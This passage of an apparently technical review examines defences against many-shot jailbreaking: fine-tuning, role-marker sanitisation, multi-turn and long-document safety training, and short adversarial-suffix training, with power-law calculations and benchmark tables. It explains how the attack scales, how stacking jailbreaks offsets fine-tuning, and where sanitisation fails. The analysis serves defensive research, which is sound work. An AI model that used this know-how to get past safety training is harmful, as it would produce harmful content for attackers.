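Reinforcement learning can penalise harmful answers only if the model sometimes produces them. Anil and colleagues therefore started from a snapshot taken before reinforcement learning, when the attack might still succeed on short prompts. The published paper describes the model as a smaller version of Claude 2.0. In the first version, from April 2024, Anil and colleagues called it Claude Instant, the name of Anthropic's smaller and faster model at the time.

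Reinforcement learning normally uses a mix of prompts for teaching helpfulness and prompts for teaching harmlessness. The team replaced the harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples and kept the rest. They used all four pairings of question and answer, and measured the curves every 50 steps up to step 200.

The pattern was the same as in supervised training. Harmful answers became less likely after a few examples in the prompt, but the exponent did not fall. Varying the share of attack prompts, up to half of the training mix, made no qualitative difference, so the helpfulness prompts were probably not weakening the training's effect. The curve's floor, K, did not shift significantly in either kind of training.

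### How much a delay is worth

In their post for general readers, Anil and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". An attacker needs more invented exchanges before the model reliably gives a harmful answer, but with enough of them the harmful answers still appear. Neither the post nor the paper gives the number of extra exchanges needed. The published curves for the models trained on attack prompts stop at a few dozen exchanges, so readers have to extrapolate from the power law to conclude that the attack eventually succeeds.

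The formula for the number of examples an attack needs, n* = (C/L)^(1/α), shows what the delay depends on. Taking natural logarithms gives

ln n* = (ln C − ln L)/α

Raising the intercept, ln C, by 1 multiplies n* by e^(1/α), which is about 55 when α is 0.25, about 7 when α is 0.5, and less than 3 when α is 1. The same improvement from training therefore increases n* much more for a model with a small exponent than for one with a large exponent.

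A delay might still be enough, as Anil and colleagues grant, for a deployed model with a bounded context. If N examples fit in the window, the developer has to raise C above L·N^α for the attack to fail. The following table uses the same invented threshold as the earlier examples, L = 0.5, with K = 0 and short examples of 125 tokens:

| Context window (tokens) | Examples that fit | C needed if α = 0.25 | C needed if α = 0.5 | C needed if α = 1 |
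|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 256 | 2.0 | 8 | 128 |
| 200,000 | 1,600 | 3.2 | 20 | 800 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 4.7 | 45 | 4,000 |

If C starts at 4 and the exponent is 0.25, a slight increase in C protects even the million-token window. With an exponent of 0.5, training has to double C for the smallest window and raise it elevenfold, to about 45, for the largest. For a one-word answer, a C of 45 would mean a probability of about 3 in 10^20 after a single example, and it is hard to see how a developer could be confident that training had achieved this. With an exponent of 1, the goal is out of reach. Larger Claude 2.0 models tended to have larger exponents, so the argument that a bounded context makes raising C sufficient is weakest for large models with long windows, which developers most want to sell.

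An attacker who combines a many-shot prompt with a second jailbreak doesn't have to undo all of the fine-tuning. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 and fine-tuning has raised C from 4 to 24. The many-shot attack alone now needs 2,304 examples, or 288,000 tokens, which don't fit in the 200,000-token window. If a second jailbreak lowers C by a quarter, to 18, the attack needs 1,296 examples, or 162,000 tokens, which fit. C is still more than four times its original value, so the model would still look much safer in tests with short prompts.

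In Anil and colleagues' tests, the jailbreak that strengthened the many-shot attack at every prompt length was a published technique that exploits the conflict between a model's helpfulness and its safety training. Other members of the team separately tested the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attack alone succeeded 31% of the time with 128 examples, and adding other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%.

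Changing the format of the invented dialogue also shifted the intercept in the attacker's favour and left the exponent about the same, possibly because the new formats differed from the safety training data. If so, fine-tuning on attack prompts in one format might delay attacks in that format more than attacks in others.

All of these tests used models without special training against many-shot prompts. Fine-tuning on attack prompts might also make a model more resistant to the second jailbreak, so that combining the two would offset less of the fine-tuning's effect than the example suggests. It might equally have no effect on the second jailbreak. The researchers' doubt about delay as a long-term solution is a reasonable inference from the power law, but they did not test it directly on a fine-tuned model.

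### Effects on in-context learning

The fine-tuning flattened only the curves for harmless answers. Before training, a prompt full of harmless answers made another harmless answer more likely, but after enough training, adding such examples made no difference. This looks like damage to in-context learning, which a mitigation should avoid.

Anil and colleagues interpret the flat curve differently. They think the model had already learned in its weights what the harmless answers looked like, so the examples in the prompt added nothing.

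The curves for harmful answers give this reading some support. They kept falling at about the same rate, so fine-tuning had not completely removed in-context learning. Harmless examples had stopped affecting the model's answers, while harmful ones affected them about as much as before, which is the opposite of what safety requires.

The results from reinforcement learning are harder to explain this way. The harmless test answers became less likely during training. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model had moved towards a different style of answering, partly because the training mix also contained general examples of helpful behaviour. If so, a prompt with many answers in the test style should have made the test answers more likely again. But the paper reports that the curve for harmless examples also became flat, meaning that adding more of them made little difference. The model may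 have learned to give less weight to harmless examples, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

A better test would use a task the model could not have learned in training, such as sorting customer complaints into categories a company has just made up. The model could get the labels right only by learning from the examples in the prompt. If its accuracy rose as quickly with added examples after fine-tuning as before, in-context learning would be intact, at least for that task. The harmless answers in the experiment can't show whether it is intact, because the model had trained on answers of the same kind.

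Anil and colleagues wanted the fine-tuned model to keep its capacity for long-context processing, and included harmless many-shot prompts in the training data. They reported no broad test of usefulness afterwards, though they could have reused the six ordinary question sets they had tried on the base model for part of one. The paper has no results for the fine-tuned models on over-refusal, long conversations or long documents, so the training may have made them only slightly less useful, or much less.

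### Training that the experiments did not cover

The experiments leave many training methods untested. The attack prompts in training had at most 10 examples, and both methods rewarded the model for its final answer without directly penalising it for learning from the harmful examples. A method that targeted this learning or used much longer prompts might affect the exponent.

Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out that qualitatively different fine-tuning could work better, though they expect this to be hard to do without making the model worse in other ways. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery reported that fine-tuning had flattened the slope in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

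## Fine-tuning combined with removing role markers

Ackerman and Panickssery combined fine-tuning with software that removes the markers showing who wrote each part of a prompt. In their tests on a small open model, the attack almost stopped working, and adding examples did little to make harmful answers more likely. If this holds for larger models and longer prompts, fine-tuning can do what it failed to do in Anthropic's experiments, which Panickssery also worked on.

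### Role markers and input sanitisation

A chat model reads a conversation as a single sequence of text. The software around the model inserts role markers, which are special tokens that label each message as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. Some models also have a role for tool output.

The markers matter for safety because a model learns to treat text differently depending on its role. As Ackerman and Panickssery explain, system text in the training data is authoritative, and assistant text usually shows the model behaving as its developer wants. User text can contain anything, including rude words and harmful requests. When a many-shot prompt uses real assistant markers, its harmful answers appear in the role where the training data usually showed good behaviour.

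Input sanitisation removes role markers from user-supplied text before the model reads it. The invented exchanges then all sit inside one user message, with no real markers to separate the "assistant" turns from the "user" turns. An attacker can still label the turns with ordinary text and hope that the model treats these labels like real markers.

Sanitisation takes little compute and no retraining, but it works only where the company controls the software. People who run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can leave the markers in. Commercial services can also be exposed. If an API accepts earlier assistant turns from the customer, the company's software puts real markers around them, so cleaning the user's messages does not affect those turns. Sanitisation should cause ordinary users little inconvenience, mainly affecting programmers who paste in chat logs or code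 that contains the markers.

There was already some reason to doubt that sanitisation would remain effective in long prompts. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the dialogue labels left the exponent about the same and even helped the attacker. They also found that the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels as the examples accumulated. The model was apparently learning from the prompt what the labels stood for. If so, longer prompts give it more opportunity to learn this and make sanitisation less effective.

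### The training

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already had ordinary safety training. They used about 4,000 examples in a single pass, because in pilot runs the model stopped improving on held-out data at about that point. With at most 8,192 tokens per example, the set contained no more than 33 million tokens. Anthropic's supervised run seems to have used about a billion, so more training can't explain their better result.

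In the attack examples, the invented assistant either answered harmful requests (8 to 49 shots per prompt) or replied to innocent questions with insults (8 to 65 shots per prompt, using data from Anil and colleagues). Every prompt ended with a good answer, either a refusal or a polite reply.

Half of the attack examples used the real markers, and the other half used imitation markers picked at random from a set of plausible ones. The imitation markers stayed the same throughout some prompts and changed from one exchange to the next in others. Both styles worked about equally well as training data.

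The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was calculated only on the final answer. This trained the model to break off from the harmful pattern without also training it to write the harmful answers that came before.

To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations about science and everyday topics, and a small number of tasks in which the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. It could only answer these correctly by learning from worked examples in the user's message. The model was therefore trained to ignore examples of bad behaviour while still following examples of a harmless task.

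### Results at the longest attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery tested the original and fine-tuned models on four sets of attack prompts, each with 100 final questions. Two sets came from the same sources as the training data but used held-out examples. The other two contained harmful requests from new sources. The longest attacks had 48 shots, or 28 in the set with the longest examples. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo then judged whether each answer was appropriate. These are Claude's verdicts:

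| Share of appropriate answers | Original model, real markers | Original model, imitation markers | Fine-tuned model, real markers | Fine-tuned model, imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, first new source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, second new source (28 shots) | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
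| Insults, source used in training | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

The columns for imitation markers show what happens under input sanitisation, because the attacker can no longer use the real ones.

Fine-tuning alone nearly eliminated the jailbreaks in all four sets. The results on the new sources are the most encouraging, since they suggest the model learned more than which particular requests to refuse.

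Sanitisation alone did just as well on harmful requests but poorly on insults. This may be because ordinary safety training consists largely of refusing harmful requests, whereas the insult prompts ask innocent questions. Even with only 4 examples and real markers, the original model answered 58% of the insult prompts appropriately, compared with at least 94% in the three harmful sets. With imitation markers, the figure at that length was no better, at 49%.

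The two judges' ratings differed by no more than three percentage points on every figure in the table except one. For the original model with imitation markers, GPT-4 Turbo rated 46% of the replies to the insult prompts as appropriate, while Claude rated only 27% of the same replies as appropriate. The measured benefit of sanitisation on this set therefore depends a good deal on which model judges whether a reply is insulting.

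After fine-tuning, sanitisation made little difference to these percentages because there was little left to improve. The largest gain was from 96% to 100%.

The perfect scores don't rule out failures, since a model that gives 100 appropriate answers out of 100 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. The researchers also tested only the model's most likely answer to each prompt. A real attacker can send the same prompt many times with randomness switched on, and needs only one harmful answer.

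### The slope and the projection to longer attacks

The argument for combining the two measures is based on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers, which Ackerman and Panickssery measured at every even number of shots from 0 to 48. With the original model and real markers, the NLL fell as shots were added on all four datasets, as the power law predicts. Imitation markers made the slope significantly flatter. Adding fine-tuning flattened it further, often completely, and the combination also raised the NLL at every length. So the power law's exponent fell towards zero and its intercept rose, whereas Anthropic's fine-tuning had only raised the intercept.

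The slope was not quite zero everywhere. On the harmful requests from the training source, the logarithm of the fine-tuned model's NLL was about 0.03 at 48 shots, and it fell by about 0.011 with each doubling. Ackerman and Panickssery used these figures to project how many shots a successful attack would need. They estimated that jailbreaks begin when the NLL reaches about 1, where its logarithm is zero. The calculation then takes two steps:

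0.03 / 0.011 ≈ 2.7 doublings

48 × 2^2.7 ≈ 310 shots

The paper's own estimate was about 2^8, or 256 shots, which would take around 32,000 tokens. The difference is unimportant because rounding in the 0.03 alone allows for about 230 to 440 shots.

The threshold of 1 is a much bigger problem. The researchers chose it by comparing two results for the original model. With real markers and 4 shots, the model answered appropriately about 94% of the time, so a few jailbreaks succeeded. With imitation markers and 48 shots, it answered appropriately 99% of the time, even though the NLL was already below 1. An NLL of 1 therefore can't mark the point at which every model starts to fail. If the fine-tuned model behaved like the original model with imitation markers, it would resist jailbreaks for longer than the projection suggests. It might also fail earlier, since the NLL covers only one wording of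 the harmful answer.

Because the exponent is so close to zero, small errors in the threshold or the intercept also change the projected number of shots greatly. Moving the threshold by 0.011 on the logarithmic scale, a change of 1% to 3% in the NLL, doubles or halves the projection. The projection is therefore unreliable, although the small slope behind it favors the defender.

### The model's real context window

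Ackerman and Panickssery describe Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as having a context window of 8,192 tokens. If so, a 32,000-token attack would be about four times as long as the model can process, and the projected weakness would not matter in practice.

The figure is too low. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 8B lists a context length of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, also gives a window of up to 128,000. The previous model, Llama 3 8B, which Meta released three months earlier, had a window of about 8,000 tokens. Gradient, a company that built a long-context version of Llama 3 8B, describes extending the window from 8,000 tokens. The two researchers had worked with Llama 3 8B in an earlier paper and may have carried the number over, or they may have limited the length themselves to save memory, which is common in fine-tuning.

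The researchers tested attacks that filled at most about a sixteenth of the context window. The projected point of failure, 32,000 tokens, is a quarter of the way into the window. At 125 tokens per shot, the full window holds about 1,000 shots. That is a little over four doublings from 48 shots, and at 0.011 per doubling, the logarithm of the NLL would drop from 0.03 to about −0.02. By the researchers' threshold, the fine-tuned model would be vulnerable to jailbreaks within its normal context length. The doubts about the threshold make this prediction weak too, but it would be easy to check. Chen and colleagues have since run attacks with 64 or more shots on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B.

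The tests also stayed within the lengths used in training. The model was trained on prompts with up to 49 shots of harmful requests and 65 of insults, and the longest test had 48. The flat curves therefore show that it resists attacks of those lengths, but not whether it would resist one with 200 shots.

Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might change in longer attacks. They argue that it probably would not, because Anil and colleagues saw no such change when they tested larger models with up to hundreds of shots. But those models had not had this kind of fine-tuning. A model trained to resist up to 65 shots could have a curve that stays flat until about that point and then falls, and experiments on models without the training would not show this.

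They suggest that if the slope did change, fine-tuning on longer attacks might be enough to fix it. This is plausible, but a developer would have to train on much longer prompts, which would take more compute, and might have to repeat the work whenever the context window grew.

### Effects on ordinary use

Anthropic's researchers reported little about how their fine-tuning affected ordinary use. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for over-refusal and also tested in-context learning and conversation, and they found few losses.

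The over-refusal test used 400 requests from OR-Bench, half of them harmful and half harmless but harmful-looking. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original model did, and at least as many of the harmful ones. This is better than expected, because safety training often makes a model more cautious in general. The harmless conversations in the training mix may explain the result, but the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the attack prompts.

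To test in-context learning, the researchers gave the model between 1 and 64 examples of a parity task. Each example was a string of sixteen ones and zeros followed by a matching string of "odds" and "evens". The rule was not explained, so the model had to work it out from the examples. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. Anthropic's experiments had not included such a test. However, the parity task resembles the number sequences in the training mix, so a task with different content would be a harder test.

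MT-Bench tests two-turn conversation with open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers. The fine-tuned model scored 7.73 overall and the original 7.85. On the second turn alone, they scored 7.12 and 7.45. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from a gain of 0.33 points to a loss of 0.57.

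The clearest cost appeared in longer conversations. The researchers showed the two judges pairs of answers, one from each model, and asked which was more appropriate. They presented each pair in both orders to guard against a preference for whichever came first. Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose as follows:

| Preceding conversation | Preferred the fine-tuned model | Preferred the original model |
|---|---|---|
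| Refusals of harmful requests, training source | 48% | 36% |
| Refusals of harmful requests, new source | 67% | 15% |
| Polite answers to innocent questions | 23% | 52% |
| Real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | 22% | 53% |

All of these differences are significant except in the first row, and GPT-4 Turbo's choices followed the same pattern. So the judges liked the fine-tuned model's refusals better and its ordinary answers less. The researchers read the answers and found that the original model gave short, generic refusals, while the fine-tuned one responded to the particular request and tried to be helpful. In ordinary conversation, however, the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

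This matters only if it affects more than style. The models' scores did not differ significantly when the judges rated one answer at a time, but the fine-tuned model scored lower in all eight comparisons (four sets of conversations and two judges). Most of the gaps were a single point, but on the Chatbot Arena conversations they were 5 points with one judge and 9 with the other. Those conversations also most require the model to keep track of what the user said earlier. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations would reduce the problem, and advise more testing before a developer uses the method in a product.

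### Other methods they tried

The researchers had hoped to avoid relying on markers. If a model could internally distinguish its own text from a user's, imitation markers would not work on it. They tried to give it this ability through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at each token to push the model towards a concept.

They tried three vectors at various layers and strengths. One came from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing. The second captured the difference between the real user and assistant markers, and the third captured the difference between the text inside user messages and the text inside assistant messages. Every version either was too weak to affect the attack or disrupted normal in-context learning as well. This would be expected if the attack and in-context learning depend on the same mechanism, although a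 crude intervention could also damage both for unrelated reasons.

The model may have treated the vectors as noise because it had never encountered them. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore added vectors during fine-tuning, including some trainable ones, but no version reliably beat fine-tuning alone. They also trained the model on preliminary exercises in using the vectors. It learned to perfectly pick out the tokens labelled as the assistant's from a random mixture, but this did not help it refuse many-shot prompts.

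In another variation, the researchers counted the invented assistant's answers towards the loss on some attack examples, along with the real final answer. Having to predict both was meant to teach the model to distinguish them more sharply. This worked very well. The curves became much flatter, and the tests of safety and usefulness looked good. But the training also involved predicting harmful text, and the researchers dropped the variation because they considered the risk that the model was learning bad behaviour too great.

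### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree about sanitisation as well as fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues found that changing the labels did not affect the slope, while Ackerman and Panickssery later found that imitation markers flattened it. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their model was too weak to interpret unfamiliar markers. They expect a larger model to follow the imitation dialogue more easily, so that sanitisation would help less and fine-tuning would matter more. This fits the earlier finding that Anthropic's model gradually came to represent substitute labels like real ones.

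They attribute the difference in fine-tuning to the imitation markers in their training data, and write that without these markers the fine-tuned model does not generalise beyond its training set. This explanation is plausible, if incomplete, because a model trained on attacks that all look alike can learn to refuse whenever it sees that format without learning to distrust the underlying pattern.

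But Anthropic's fine-tuning seems also to have failed against attacks of the same kinds and lengths as those in its training data. A lack of variety in the markers explains a failure against unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't obviously explain this one.

The length of the training prompts may matter more. Anthropic's contained 1 to 10 shots, and those in the later study contained 8 to 65. Forty harmful answers in a row are a much clearer sign of an attack than three, so the later study's model may have learned to recognize attacks more easily. The later study's short test prompts are a weaker explanation. They are a good reason to doubt that its result extends to hundreds of shots, but Anthropic saw the slope persist even when testing its fine-tuned models on at most 30 shots.

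Model size could also have affected the result. Exponents tended to grow with size in the Claude 2.0 family, so an 8-billion-parameter model may start with a fairly flat curve that training doesn't have to change as much. If so, the method could fail on the large models that developers most need to protect.

The later study also mixed ordinary conversations and number tasks into its data and took its harmful requests from other sources. But different test questions can't fully explain the difference in results, because the insult set came from Anil and colleagues and fine-tuning worked on it too.

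Nobody seems to have published a replication on a larger model. A developer could test the explanations by fine-tuning several copies of one large model, with and without imitation markers and on short and long attack prompts, and measuring each copy's curve out to several hundred shots. If only the copies trained with imitation markers had flat curves, Ackerman and Panickssery would be right about the cause. If the curves stayed flat only up to the length of the longest training prompts, developers would still need a context cap or some other defence for longer prompts.

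## Training on long conversations, long documents and explicit reasoning

Developers can also make a model safer with training that doesn't imitate many-shot prompts. Researchers have trained models on whole harmful conversations and on long documents. OpenAI has tested whether models it trained to reason before answering resist attacks better when they reason for longer. All three approaches improved safety in the researchers' own tests. But most of the attacks in those tests were either short or long in a different way from many-shot prompts, so the results are mostly indirect evidence about many-shot jailbreaking. Only OpenAI's study varied the length of many-shot prompts.

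### Safety training on whole conversations

In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user works towards a harmful request over several messages that each look fairly innocent on their own. The model generates the earlier replies itself, whereas in a many-shot prompt they are made up. Safety training on single requests can fail to prevent this attack, because the earlier turns make the harmful request look like a natural next step.

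In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a target model against each other. The attacker had 7 billion parameters and held conversations of up to 5 turns with the target. In each of three rounds, the team drew 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, collected the conversations and updated both models, so the target faced a stronger attacker each time.

The target model learned from pairs of alternative replies to the same message. To compare two replies, the team continued the conversation from each one to its end, and a reward model scored the two endings for harmlessness and helpfulness. An innocent-looking reply in turn 2 therefore scored badly if it led to a harmful answer in turn 5.

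Let Δ(r) be the amount by which training changes the log probability of a reply r. For two replies r and r′, whose endings score R and R′, training minimises

[(Δ(r) − Δ(r′))/η − (R − R′)]²

where η sets how far the model may move in one round. The expression is zero when Δ(r) − Δ(r′) = η(R − R′), so a reply gains on its rival in proportion to how much better its ending was. With η = 0.5 and endings 2 points apart (invented numbers), the odds of the better reply over the other rise by a factor of about 2.7.

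The team trained two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B, with these results:

| | Zephyr, before | Zephyr, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the trained attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| Harmful answers, single requests (BeaverTails) | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| Harmful answers, conversations (CoSafe) | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
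| Conversation score (MT-Bench) | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| Instruction-following score (AlpacaEval) | 78.4 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 70.2 |

Almost a quarter of the attacks still worked, but usefulness hardly changed. Zephyr also became more resistant to two multi-turn attacks that were not part of its training, with success rates falling from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%.

The effect on over-refusal is unclear. Guo and colleagues list an improvement in Zephyr's XSTest score from 0.283 to 0.231 (lower is better), but they write in the text that wrong refusals rose by 5.62%. Their method also uses an estimated 2,158 tokens, compared with 1,792 for training on the last turn alone, because the conversations have to run to the end.

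In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for the turns at which a conversation becomes dangerous. They used a search program that tries many ways of continuing a conversation and records, for each turn, the share of continuations that ended in a jailbreak. They built the training data from the harmful answers at the end of successful attacks and from earlier turns where this share was above a threshold. The model rewrote its own reply at each of these turns to make it safer.

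The model then learned to prefer the rewritten reply through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs. With Δ now measured against the original model, the loss is

−log σ(β[Δ(safe) − Δ(unsafe)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. DPO uses only which reply is better, whereas Guo and colleagues also use how much better its ending was. Yan and colleagues write in their introduction that they weight the examples by risk, but the loss they print has no such weights. The risk only decides which turns enter the training data.

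They compared the method with standard DPO on three models, using ActorAttack, an attack by another group, and their own attack:

| Model | Training | ActorAttack success | MUSE attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 14.0% | 36.0% | 7.14 |
| | Standard DPO | 4.0% | 3.5% | 6.96 |
| | MUSE | 1.0% | 1.5% | 6.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | None added | 13.0% | 44.5% | 7.98 |
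| | Standard DPO | 4.5% | 7.0% | 7.98 |
| | MUSE | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 57.0% | 78.5% | 7.96 |
| | Standard DPO | 38.5% | 54.5% | 7.99 |
| | MUSE | 14.5% | 47.5% | 7.83 |

For the Llama models, standard DPO accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The added turns made a large difference only for Qwen against ActorAttack, and the MUSE attack still succeeded against Qwen almost half the time. The training data came from attacks on Llama-3-8B, so it contained that model's mistakes rather than Qwen's, which may be why Qwen gained less.

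Scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge stayed about the same. Yan and colleagues report no statistically significant decline on any of their four usefulness tests, but the MT-Bench score fell for all three models, most for Llama-3-8B. MT-Bench is the only one of the four that measures conversation, and none of them measures over-refusal.

Protection against single-prompt jailbreaks was uneven. The success rate of one attack that rewrites the request fell from 9.5% to zero on Llama-3-8B, but the rate for an attack that hides the request in computer code fell only from 27.5% to 26.0%. An attack using other languages still worked on Qwen about 75% of the time.

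These methods might help against many-shot jailbreaking if they taught a model to judge each request on its merits, whatever came before it. But the conversations in *MTSA* had at most 5 turns, and Guo and colleagues found that their attacker did worse in longer ones. The harmfulness of the replies peaked at turn 3 and had fallen by turn 8. A many-shot prompt gets stronger over hundreds of exchanges, so success in these short conversations is little evidence about the exponent for many-shot attacks. Chen and colleagues have since compared both methods with adding an example refusal to the prompt.

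### Safety training on long documents

A model may also become less safe when a harmful request comes with a long document. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,543 cases, each pairing web documents on a sensitive subject with an instruction likely to produce a harmful answer. The documents averaged 5,424 words. The team ran 16 models from around 2024 with and without the documents. A group of language models judged the answers, and on a test set their judgments matched the correct label 92% of the time.

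Every model was less safe with the documents. But the scoring exaggerates the drop. With a document, a case counted as safe only if the model answered safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. Without one, a single safe answer was enough. If a model answers safely 90% of the time and the two answers are independent, it will pass the double test only 81% of the time. Squaring the score without documents therefore gives a rough idea of how much the stricter rule alone could lower it:

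| Model | Safe without document | Safe with document | First score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The stricter rule could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku but far from all of it for the small open models. It explains less if the two answers tend to agree, as they probably do in practice. Lu and colleagues found that document relevance and input length both made models less safe, so length is only part of the problem.

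A different *LongSafety*, from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), is a training set of 17,000 long inputs with safe answers, averaging 40,900 tokens each. In some inputs only the question is harmful, while in others part or all of the document is. The team designed three tasks with fully harmful documents. One joined many harmful dialogues together, as in many-shot jailbreaking, and the other two used crime fiction. The training set includes only one of the three.

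The team fine-tuned six open models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, then gave them multiple-choice questions about long inputs. The score is the share of questions on which the model picked the one safe and relevant response out of four options. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 51.4% to 66.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 43.2% to 50.6%. On fully harmful documents, Qwen gained 17 percentage points and Llama gained 12. These figures combine the tasks, so they don't isolate the effect on many-shot prompts.

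One exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on partially harmful documents, falling from 52.5% to 43.5%, although Huang and colleagues write that all the models improved on every type. Multiple choice is also a weak test of what a model will write, because a model can recognise the safe option in a list and still write a harmful answer of its own. Lu and colleagues make this criticism, and Huang and colleagues list the format among their limitations.

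To find out whether the long documents mattered, the team trained two models on the same questions and answers with the documents removed. They mixed each safety dataset with general long-input training data and compared the results:

| Safety data added | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF (ordinary short data) | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails (ordinary short data) | 46.4% | 50.8% |
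| New questions without documents | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| New questions with documents | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data and general long-input training are not enough. The documents added 4 to 5 points, but training on the questions without documents produced more than three fifths of the gain, so the choice of questions seems to have mattered more than the length. The documents made a larger difference on SALAD-Bench, a short-prompt test with added jailbreaks, where Llama scored 33.7% after training with them and 13.8% without them.

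Usefulness mostly stayed steady or improved. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost 5 points on LongBench, a test of long-document work, but lost 1.6 on a harder version. The method also needed fairly little training, as safety stopped improving after about 400 steps, or 3,200 examples.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens to see whether the training carried over to longer inputs. Qwen kept its 15-point gain at both lengths, but Llama's gain shrank to 3.4 points at 64,000 tokens and 1.4 at 128,000. These lengths seem to be upper limits, since in the main test the team cut the middle out of any input over 32,000 tokens. The average test input was 41,900 tokens long, so raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 may have changed few of them. The results suggest some transfer to longer inputs but do not fully test inputs of 128,000 tokens.

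### From short attacks to longer ones

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, present a theorem about this transfer. It concerns adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an optimisation program finds and adds to the end of a harmful request. Training against long suffixes takes a lot of computation because the program has to search for them. The researchers argue that training on suffixes whose length grows in proportion to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M.

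The theorem concerns a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and linear attention. The prompt contains N examples, each a list of d numbers and a label that is a weighted sum of them. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples to predict the label of a final item. An attacker adds M more examples and shifts the numbers in each by a limited distance, so as to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If the model trains against M_train such examples and then meets M_test, its expected error is at most

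O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test²/M_train⁴)

where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. It stays the same if M_test grows fourfold and M_train doubles, which is where the square root comes from.

The result requires that the number of added examples be at most a constant multiple of N, that the permitted shift be of order √d, and that the model start from particular weights and train for an unlimited time. The model also trains on an upper bound of the true loss, because the true loss was too hard to analyse.

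Short training is "enough" only in the sense that it keeps the bound from growing as attacks get longer. At any given length, the bound is much weaker than with full-length training. For an attack with 100 added examples, the last term is of order N² if training used 10 added examples, and of order N²/10,000 if it used 100. An upper bound may lie far above the real error, so the practical case for short training depends on the experiments.

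Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on jailbreak suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the same program produced the suffixes for training and testing, the attack success rate rose with √M_test/M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. The correlation was above 0.7 in all five models. Attacks from other programs gave mixed results, partly because two of them had almost stopped working. Training on 20-token suffixes took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes, and cut the success rate by at least 30% in every setting. The models became less useful, but judges rated their answers about as good as or better than those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

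None of this covers many-shot jailbreaking. The longest suffix is 120 tokens, about the length of one short example in a many-shot prompt. Fu and colleagues use each added example in the theorem to represent a token of the suffix rather than a shot. The attacker in the theorem also makes only limited changes to the inputs, whereas a many-shot attacker writes both the questions and the answers to teach the model a consistent pattern.

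Training on longer suffixes didn't reliably help against other kinds of attack either. PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones. For many-shot prompts, the closest evidence is still Anil and colleagues' fine-tuning on short attacks, which only raised the intercept.

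### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, and usually does better on difficult problems when it can write more. Longer reasoning might also help against many-shot prompts, because the model can work out which text contains the user's request and whether its rules allow an answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's 2024 models. They varied how much the models reasoned when answering and did no additional training against the attacks.

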